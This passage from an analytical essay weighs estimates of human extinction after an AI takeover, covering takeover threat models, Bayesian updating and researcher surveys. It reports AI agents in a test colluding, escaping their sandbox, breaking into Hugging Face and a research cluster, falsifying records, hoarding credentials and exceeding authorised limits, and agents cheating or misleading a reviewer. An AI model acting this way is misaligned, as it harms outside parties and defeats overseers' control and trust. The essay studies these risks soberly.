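The largest part of the risk comes from industrial expansion. An AI trying to obtain as much energy and material as possible might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart, killing people as a by-product. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to prevent it. But an AI that could go on to use the resources of other stars and galaxies would give up very little by sparing people. He estimates that doing so would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of everything it could eventually obtain. Even a very weak reason to keep people alive might therefore be enough.

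He puts the chance of such a reason at about 85 percent. Training might leave the AI with a slight concern for people, or the AI might expect a reward from someone else who cares about them, such as aliens it meets later. He also includes acausal trade, in which parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. He thinks a weak reason would fail about 20 percent of the time, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AI systems, or never gets round to something that matters so little to it. This leaves about a 70 percent chance that a weak reason exists and is enough. Stronger motives, and the possibility that the AI doesn't want rapid expansion, raise the chance of survival a little further.

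In an online discussion in 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's 25 percent gives a roughly 9 percent chance that AI takes over within ten years and that everyone is dead within 300 years after that. Their estimates also give a person alive today about a 17 percent chance of dying because of a takeover that happens within ten years.

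### Would an AI have a reason to spare anyone?

MIRI's leaders think everyone would almost certainly die. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, most probably by consuming the Earth's resources for some other purpose. Greenblatt agrees that this would happen if the AI had no reason to prevent it, so the disagreement is about whether it would have such a reason.

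A superintelligence would not need people's help. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on the site, argues that almost any problem has a more efficient solution than people. In chess, a person working with a computer now plays worse than the computer alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that differ more than people do and use less energy. This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to employ us, but it does not affect Greenblatt's estimate, which depends on people needing few resources to keep alive rather than on their being useful.

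*Resources for Chapter 5* gives MIRI's position that AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. In a reply to Greenblatt on X, Soares added that any weak preference about humans would probably be distorted, and that keeping existing people alive would probably not be the best way to satisfy it. A reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI satisfying such a preference with crude simulated humans who praise it all day.

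The same reader's deeper objection was that a takeover would be evidence that the AI does not care about people. Developers would have to do very well at alignment to give an AI real concern for people, and success at that level would probably prevent a takeover. The reader allowed at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to spare us, counting kindness and trade together. By Greenblatt's own reasoning, that would put the probability of extinction given takeover at 85 to 90 percent or more. Most of the gap between his 25 percent and MIRI's near-certainty comes from different estimates of the chance that an AI would have such a reason.

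Greenblatt replied to critics in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks an AI could easily come to have some small respect for the wishes of existing beings without any serious work on alignment, since people have it too. He argues that even someone who wanted to do as much good as possible would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter objected that people are a single example and that minds with a different history would have different values. The commenter added that if concern for humans came so easily, alignment should be fairly easy too, because developers would only have to strengthen that concern.

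Another objection is that an AI that cares slightly about humans might not give them even a small share of its resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer that humanity survive, other things being equal, but prefer an extra galaxy to human survival. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI gives up a billionth of its resources however rich it becomes. That answers the objection, but it narrows the range of motives that would save us. He later put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35 percent.

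If there is a 35 percent chance that AI would care about humans, the chance of extinction is about 65 percent or more unless someone pays AI to keep humans alive. A much lower estimate therefore depends on trade. Soares thinks the idea that AI would sell copies of people to aliens is too specific to deserve a high probability, and he points out that most versions of it include a step that most people would call death.

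An AI might instead preserve humanity in case a buyer exists, but it could do so by storing scanned brains. A commenter argued that stored copies would suit the widest range of buyers, including those merely curious about us, and that an AI could use them to rebuild the solar system later if somebody wanted the original. Greenblatt expects buyers who care about people to care about what those people want, which for most people would mean staying alive in the ordinary way. Nobody has evidence that such buyers exist or of what they would want, so I would not change the estimate much in either direction because of them. The case for survivors is therefore weaker than Greenblatt's original 85 percent suggests, but his 35 percent for caring alone is still far too high to support the claim that everyone would almost certainly die.

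In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25 percent to perhaps 35 percent. He also gave a 25 percent chance of something effectively like extinction, apparently from the same cause. If the cause is the same and his other estimates haven't changed, his total probability of extinction given an AI takeover would be about one in three.

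### How many survivors would make "everyone" wrong?

In a 2024 discussion of MIRI's public statements, Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded to a complaint that its leaders say AI will kill everyone without really being committed to it. He wrote that he would not be comfortable with such confident wording if he saw, for example, a 10 percent chance that humanity gets "a small future" on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo. He thought the chance was far lower, and would be surprised if Soares put it at 10 percent or more.

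His threshold also follows from arithmetic, since anyone who sees a 10 percent chance that some people would survive a takeover cannot put extinction by that route above 90 percent. Yet Soares had written earlier that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small future for survivors. He had not thought much about which version of it was most likely, because losing the rest of the universe mattered far more to him. This is hard to reconcile with his later figure of at least 95 percent, unless he has since ruled these futures out or counts most of them as death.

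MIRI does not claim complete certainty. The book's website compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might just manage to save them. Greenblatt thinks that a takeover would be terrible whether it killed a quarter of humanity or nine tenths, and that the difference should not change what people do. That is reasonable advice for policy, but it does not establish whether a headline figure is a probability of extinction.

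### Could an AI kill every last person?

People are hard to exterminate because there are so many of them in so many places. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could do it anyway. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to find one. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

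Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The team took pandemics more seriously and judged that one could plausibly cause extinction, though communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. The team expected people to survive faster ordinary climate change by moving, to the poles if necessary, but thought that deliberately manipulating the climate on a huge scale could leave nowhere habitable.

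Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be very hard for an AI but not impossible. The team thought an AI would fail unless it had extinction as an objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, could persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and could keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer accepts that somebody could build such an AI, perhaps by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarised the study as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

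The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that taking power by force rarely requires killing everyone first. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A reader objected that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to methods of killing everyone.

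Both are right. The RAND study concerns an AI that has to kill people who can still resist and hide, which is closest to Greenblatt's third cause, the takeover itself. He puts the chance of extinction from that cause at only 5 percent. The study has much less bearing on his largest cause, in which an AI with total power makes the planet uninhabitable over decades or centuries. MIRI's scenario does not need the first of RAND's four conditions either, because people die as a side effect of the AI pursuing some other objective.

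The study may also understate the danger during a takeover. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to fear sabotage or a rival AI, and would be safer with nearly everyone dead. Greenblatt replied that coups often involve surprisingly little killing, and that an AI could build up power slowly without provoking a response. Two commenters pointed out that coup leaders want a population to rule and other countries to trade with. An AI might want neither. Another critic thought that a takeover would rarely stop at killing about half of humanity, because if the oceans were about to boil, people would fight, and the AI would either lose or finish them off. By this critic's numbers, about 78 percent of takeovers end with everyone dead or a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity.

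Several arguments about AI risk fail to distinguish human extinction from the survival of a small group in captivity. To avoid this confusion, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 8 October 2026) separates three outcomes: the disappearance of all living humans, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. It also distinguishes a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has already died out. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and every attempt to preserve a surviving group would fail. Evidence that AI could start a disaster is not evidence that all of these would fail.

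Sienicki and Sienicki agree with MIRI that a badly specified objective or careless use could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even without hostility. They do not estimate a probability, and their framework gives no basis for choosing between Greenblatt's figure and MIRI's. It does show what is missing when a high figure relies only on the difficulty of alignment.

### Christiano's separate figures

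*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows the separate probabilities that Christiano gave for several of these outcomes in 2023. In these estimates, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22 percent | 15 percent by AI that people build, 7 percent by smarter AI that those systems build later |
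| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20 percent | 11 percent from a takeover, 9 percent from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46 percent | 22 percent takeover, 9 percent deaths without one, 15 percent other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

In about half of the takeover scenarios Christiano considers, weighted by probability, most people die. This matches his comment, collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, that a takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions. These figures don't measure literal extinction, because billions could survive even if "most people" died. If we multiply Christiano's 22 percent chance of takeover by Greenblatt's 25 percent chance that a takeover causes extinction, we get a 5.5 percent chance of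 extinction through takeover. That is about an eighth of the 46 percent that a list of p(doom) estimates might give for Christiano.

In the September 2026 statement that Axios quoted, Christiano also separated loss of control from mass death. He expects a superintelligence built without more robust alignment to escape human control, but wrote only that most people "could" die as a result.

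## How much should the behaviour of today's AI systems change the estimate?

The arguments for a high estimate mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet. In 2026, however, AI agents broke into real companies' computers, and researchers reported progress in training bad behaviour out of models. How far either development should move an estimate depends on how much more likely it was in a doomed world, where AI will kill everyone unless there is a policy response, than in a safe one.

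### Updating with odds

The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence given doomed) / P(evidence given safe)

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an old house has serious damp. She notices a musty smell, which she would expect in 80 percent of damp houses and 20 percent of dry ones. The smell is four times as likely if the house is damp, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent. If she expected every old house to smell musty, the smell would not change her estimate.

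Moving from 10 to 90 percent takes evidence that is 81 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one.

| Starting estimate | After evidence twice as likely in a doomed world | Five times as likely | Ten times as likely | Factor needed to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent | 9 percent | 891 |
| 5 percent | 9.5 percent | 21 percent | 34 percent | 171 |
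| 10 percent | 18 percent | 36 percent | 53 percent | 81 |
| 50 percent | 67 percent | 83 percent | 91 percent | 9 |

A single finding can have a factor of 81 only if it had at most a 1.2 percent chance of happening in a safe world, because no probability can exceed 100 percent. Four weaker findings with a factor of 3 each also multiply to 81, provided that each adds evidence the others did not. Someone at 95 percent needs a factor of 171 in the other direction to come down to 10 percent.

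### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each AI agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, and OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards it uses for customers. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible.

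Agents that were stuck found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They then gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security staff noticed on 19 July, eleven days after the agents set up their message board.

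The agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to get the correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check their method too. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

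Some details support a higher estimate. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. One agent paused because it had no authorisation, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that the group might use later. That is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, whose stronger forms Thorstad doubts.

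Other details make the incident less alarming. METR found that the agents falsified some records of their actions, but did so to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had not switched on monitoring for the original test, but its monitoring system, in its current form, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

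A break-in like this one was very likely by 2026 in a doomed world, perhaps 90 percent likely, but it was also fairly likely in a safe one. AI systems have been finding unintended ways to score well for at least a decade, and in this case a company gave very persistent agents impossible tasks with reduced safeguards. If the chance in a safe world was 45 percent, the break-in was twice as likely in a doomed world, which raises an estimate of 10 percent to about 18 percent. Anyone who went from 10 to 90 percent because of the break-in would have to think that a safe world had almost no chance of producing it.

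The investigation did not cover the most informative question, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because METR had agreed with OpenAI not to examine it. METR also relied on AI systems to read much of the material, though it called them often unreliable. Agents that resisted shutdown, or deceived their developers to keep power after the test, would be much stronger evidence of danger, because they would be less likely to appear in a world where AI is safe.

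### Tests before release

In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had just reported that the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, did better than an older model in this respect, and had called it its most aligned model so far, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

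A safe world would also contain faulty models, and companies that found the faults and held the models back. OpenAI had required an alignment test before anyone inside the company could use Astra or similar models. The failed release also adds little to the evidence from the break-in, because the main fault in both cases was going beyond authorised limits. If 60 percent of doomed worlds and 50 percent of safe ones would have produced a decision to hold a model back by now, the factor is 1.2.

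Someone who expects disaster from superintelligence would also expect low risk ratings for its predecessors, so the low ratings that optimists can cite are weak evidence against that view. In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. These ratings cover only those two models, which almost nobody expects to cause extinction. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios noted, found that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control.

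The ratings also depend on tests that have missed serious problems. After its models broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a task with no permitted solution, but says the most concerning behaviour remains hard to find before release. If low ratings were 80 percent likely when AI would cause extinction and 95 percent likely when it would not, they would lower an extinction estimate of 10 percent to 8.6 percent.

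### Training bad behaviour away

A study from August 2026 offers better evidence for optimism, because it tested whether AI could help solve the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, power-seeking, flattery of users and cheating on a measure of success.

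For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model, saw its score and tried again. Each attempt had about thirty minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities. The researchers also kept one test for each behaviour hidden from the agents to check whether the improvement was real.

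The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, and the humans closed 20 percent. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

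In another experiment, a weaker AI trained a stronger one, as would happen if people used today's AI to align a superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic had released.

The main limit is that all ten problems already had good tests. "Deception" meant that a model under pressure stated something it knew to be false, and some of the tests for power-seeking were text adventure games. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to research that is hard to check, or to failures that nobody has noticed. They did not test whether the improvements last after further training on other tasks. They may also have missed some damage to the models' abilities. Scores for following instructions fell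 in all ten cases, by up to 12 points, and the check might not detect a drop of about that size.

The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In most of these they repeated the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight they tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues admit that an AI agent more determined to score well could tamper with the scoring, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to do.

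Success on measurable problems was likely in both kinds of world, but somewhat more likely in a safe one, where alignment is easier. If the chance was 60 percent in a doomed world and 80 percent in a safe one, the factor is 0.75. If the four findings are treated as independent, their factors multiply to about 1.5. That would raise an estimate of 10 percent to 14 percent, and one of 95 percent to just under 97. These inputs are rough judgements, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. Even if the break-in was ten times as likely in a doomed world, the combined factor would raise a 10 percent estimate only to 46 percent.

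### Do results on current models carry over to superintelligence?

MIRI would object to counting the good results at all, because it holds that tests on weak systems provide little evidence about systems able to take over. On that view, good behaviour today is about equally likely whether or not AI will cause human extinction, so observing it multiplies the odds of extinction by a factor close to 1.

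Critics answer that a view is hard to test if no present result could lower it. The rules of probability support part of this complaint. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have after seeing the evidence, so if misbehaviour would raise it, the absence of misbehaviour must lower it. Using the figures above, the break-in raises an estimate of 10 percent to 18 percent, but if 2026 had passed without any such incident, it should have fallen to 2 percent.

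The two changes need not be the same size, though. If everyone expects good behaviour, seeing it changes the estimate little, while a rare failure can change it a lot. A misaligned system might also behave well to get through testing, but an aligned one would have little reason to break into a company. MIRI can therefore reasonably give more weight to the break-in than to a good test score. But if it dismisses good results because weak systems are poor evidence about strong ones, it cannot give the break-in much weight as evidence about superintelligence either. Sceptics are similarly inconsistent if they dismiss the break-in as a product of artificial test conditions and then cite good results from equally artificial tests.

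Trends across generations of models are more informative than any one result because they show what happens as systems become more capable. So far the trends are mixed. OpenAI found that cheating has become more complex as its models have improved, and that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the July incident. Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning has decreased across its released models. eWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits more often than its predecessor, but that its written reasoning is less useful for monitoring it.

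MIRI's position is partly testable. If researchers could give a model a chosen goal and verify that goal from the model's internal workings, this would contradict the premise that nobody can choose an AI's goals precisely. The study by Chen and colleagues does not do this, because its tests measure behaviour. If MIRI is right that behavioural results barely matter, its figure depends almost entirely on its theoretical argument, and the events of 2026 did little to strengthen that argument.

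### People who changed their estimates

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a figure of 2 percent in 2023 and 5 to 50 percent in October 2026. The new range multiplies the odds by between 2.6 and 49, but part of the change may come from how he defined doom. He said the answer depended on what counts as doom, and he included all kinds of ways humans might doom themselves with AI playing a causal role, which covers much more than extinction by a misaligned system.

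Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, used to put the chance of total extinction at 0.1 percent. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he says that three years earlier he thought language models could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or teaching them how, for example by helping bioterrorists. He still thinks that was probably true of the models of early 2023, which could only talk. In an interview with Shapira, who hosts a debate series about AI risk, he said he now expects very powerful AI to resemble a genie before it resembles a god, and that "a genie is more dangerous than a god".

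The blogger Liam Robins published his calculations, so it is easier to see how much the evidence changed his estimate. In a 2026 follow-up to *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), he raised his estimate to 17.42 percent, about 6 times the figure in the earlier title, although he cited his earlier figure as 3.38 percent. The estimate from his own model had risen only from 37.5 to 42.2 percent. Most of the increase came from discounting that model less heavily. With the old discount, his final figure would have been about 4 percent.

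The year's incidents made Robins more worried in one way and less worried in another. AI systems had done things they described as wrong, which made him doubt that more intelligent systems will be more moral. But the incidents were also serious enough to get attention without being catastrophic, which made him more hopeful that dangers will appear gradually and people will have time to react. He still thought it more likely than not that developers would fail to stop a rogue superintelligence.

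Reductions are harder to find. One forum contributor went from about 5 percent to about 1 percent over a couple of years, also a factor of about 5, but said the numbers were "vibes" and might be very wrong. The developer of the speech website 15.ai, who goes by 15, barely changed his estimate. In September 2026 he admired an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, but kept his estimate of extinction by 2100 below 1 percent because he expects people always to find ways to intervene, so his figure assumes some human response.

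## What do surveys of researchers find?

Most AI researchers have never published an estimate, and the people who explain theirs in public are a small and unusual group. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016, and the typical answer has been 5 or 10 percent. Groups with a particular interest in the risk give higher averages, from about a third to more than half.

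### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 took part. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they divided the respondents at random among three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they had a deadline.

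| Cause and deadline | Number who answered | Median | Share who gave at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5 percent | 47 percent |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10 percent | 51 percent |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5 percent | 41 percent |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The mean, or ordinary average, was 16.2 percent for the first version, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of those answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so at most about one respondent in twenty gave a figure above 90 percent.

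The median answer to the second version was twice as high as the median answer to the first, though it should not have been higher at all. The second version asked only about extinction caused by losing control of AI systems, which cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in any way. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version, but naming a specific danger may have made it easier to imagine. The gap between 47 and 51 percent is also small enough that chance could explain it.

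All respondents also answered a broader question. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among five long-term outcomes for humanity. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent. The assumption should raise the risk or leave it unchanged, but this mean is little more than half of 16.2 percent. Perhaps people think harder about good outcomes when they have to give them a share of the total.

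The format of an answer can have a far larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk from AI. Some first read the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who saw no such examples.

Researchers who write "5 percent" may mean something tiny. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001 percent and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. She adds that many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and that those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Her reply makes it unlikely that the typical respondent meant a negligible risk, but it does not show that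 respondents could tell a risk of 5 percent from one of 2 percent.

### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent, up from 16.2 percent.

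The median doubled even though opinion had moved only a little. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many choose 5 or 10 percent and few choose anything in between. Across the three versions together, the share who gave at least 10 percent rose from about 47 percent to 51 percent, which was enough to move the median from 5 percent to 10 percent.

The results also limit how many respondents can have agreed with MIRI. Across the three versions, the mean answer was 18.2 percent, and 26 percent of respondents gave at least 25 percent. At most about 14 percent can have answered 90 percent or higher. That maximum assumes that everyone else gave the lowest answer the reported shares allow, so that 49 percent of respondents answered 0, 25 percent answered 10, 12 percent answered 25 and 14 percent answered 90. Real answers are more spread out, so the true share is almost certainly much smaller.

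None of these questions specified that governments and companies would do nothing, so each answer reflects the policy response that person expected. Someone who gives 10 percent overall could still agree with MIRI's conditional figure, but only if they thought a response was at least 89 percent likely and expected it to remove nearly all the danger. For someone who gives 5 percent, a response would have to be at least 94 percent likely. Few researchers can have been that confident in a policy response, so the typical respondent probably disagrees with MIRI about how dangerous AI would be without one, as well as about how governments will act.

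The answers also predate the events of 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, so the comparison is only a rough sign that researchers have become more worried.

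### Who replies

Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10 percent did so in the fourth survey. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. For example, if worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested in early 2024 that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm.

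The size of such a bias depends on how much the two groups' estimates differ. Suppose a quarter of researchers are worried and would give 40 percent on average, while the rest would give 8 percent. The true mean would be 16 percent. If the worried researchers are twice as likely to reply, they make up 40 percent of the sample, and the survey mean rises to about 21 percent. That difference of about 5 percentage points is much smaller than the gap between the typical researcher's estimate and MIRI's.

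AI Impacts took several steps to keep researchers who feared AI from being overrepresented. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and AI Impacts paid respondents $50. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because they feared AI, and their median was also 5 percent.

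Some of the known biases would make the published figures too low. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply gave higher medians. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like this may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. One possible reason is that people who think AI is likely to kill everyone might well choose other careers.

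The surveys also include too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. Those people may have different expectations about AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. That disagreement concerns the first premise of MIRI's argument, so a survey with more company researchers might produce higher figures, though 25 interviews are too few to estimate how much higher.

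### Groups that chose the subject

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which four groups were given the same question and their answers differed considerably. Respondents were asked to assume that machines will at some point be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Mean probability of an existential catastrophe |
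|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24 percent |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18 percent |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8 percent |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6 percent |

The highest group mean is four times the lowest. Müller and Bostrom give an overall mean of 18 percent, but attendees of the two conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 replies and raised it. If each group counted equally, the mean would be 14 percent. Neither figure represents AI experts in general, because the number of replies from each group depended on how many people the organisers invited and how willing those people were to answer.

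The same caution applies to a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, so the figures could include the risk from nuclear war or a natural pandemic.

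The respondents had already chosen to work on such risks, so they are probably more worried than other researchers. One critic of the survey estimated that the people invited represent only about 30 percent of the thinking in the field. Yet 50 of the 59 respondents gave a probability below 70 percent. A figure above 90 percent is therefore rare even among people who study the subject full-time, though some of them might give one if they had to assume no policy response.

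Interviews are even harder to generalise from. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI laboratories") reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts. Palisade acknowledges that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part. The interviews show that some well-informed employees are very worried, but they don't show how common that worry is.

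### An audience that assumed no intervention

One survey did ask respondents to assume something close to no policy response. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the event, audience members answered the main AI Impacts question with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) analysed the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys, out of about 180 who attended.

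The audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent before the event and 56.9 percent afterwards. The first figure is higher than the 16.2 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023, but the added instruction is not the only possible reason. Most of the audience were not AI researchers, they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and AI had advanced for more than two years. To isolate the effect of the instruction, the organisers would have had to ask half the audience the question without it.

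The answer options may also have affected the results. The AI researchers typed in a number, while the Harvard audience chose among seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares converted each range to its midpoint, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million counted as 2.5 percent. The middle option was 40 to 60 percent, labeled "roughly a coin flip", and people without a firm opinion often choose the middle of a scale.

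The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a conversation of about 35 minutes in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections, and questions from the audience. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher range than before, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The effect was strongest among those who knew least about the subject.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
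|---|---|---|---|---|
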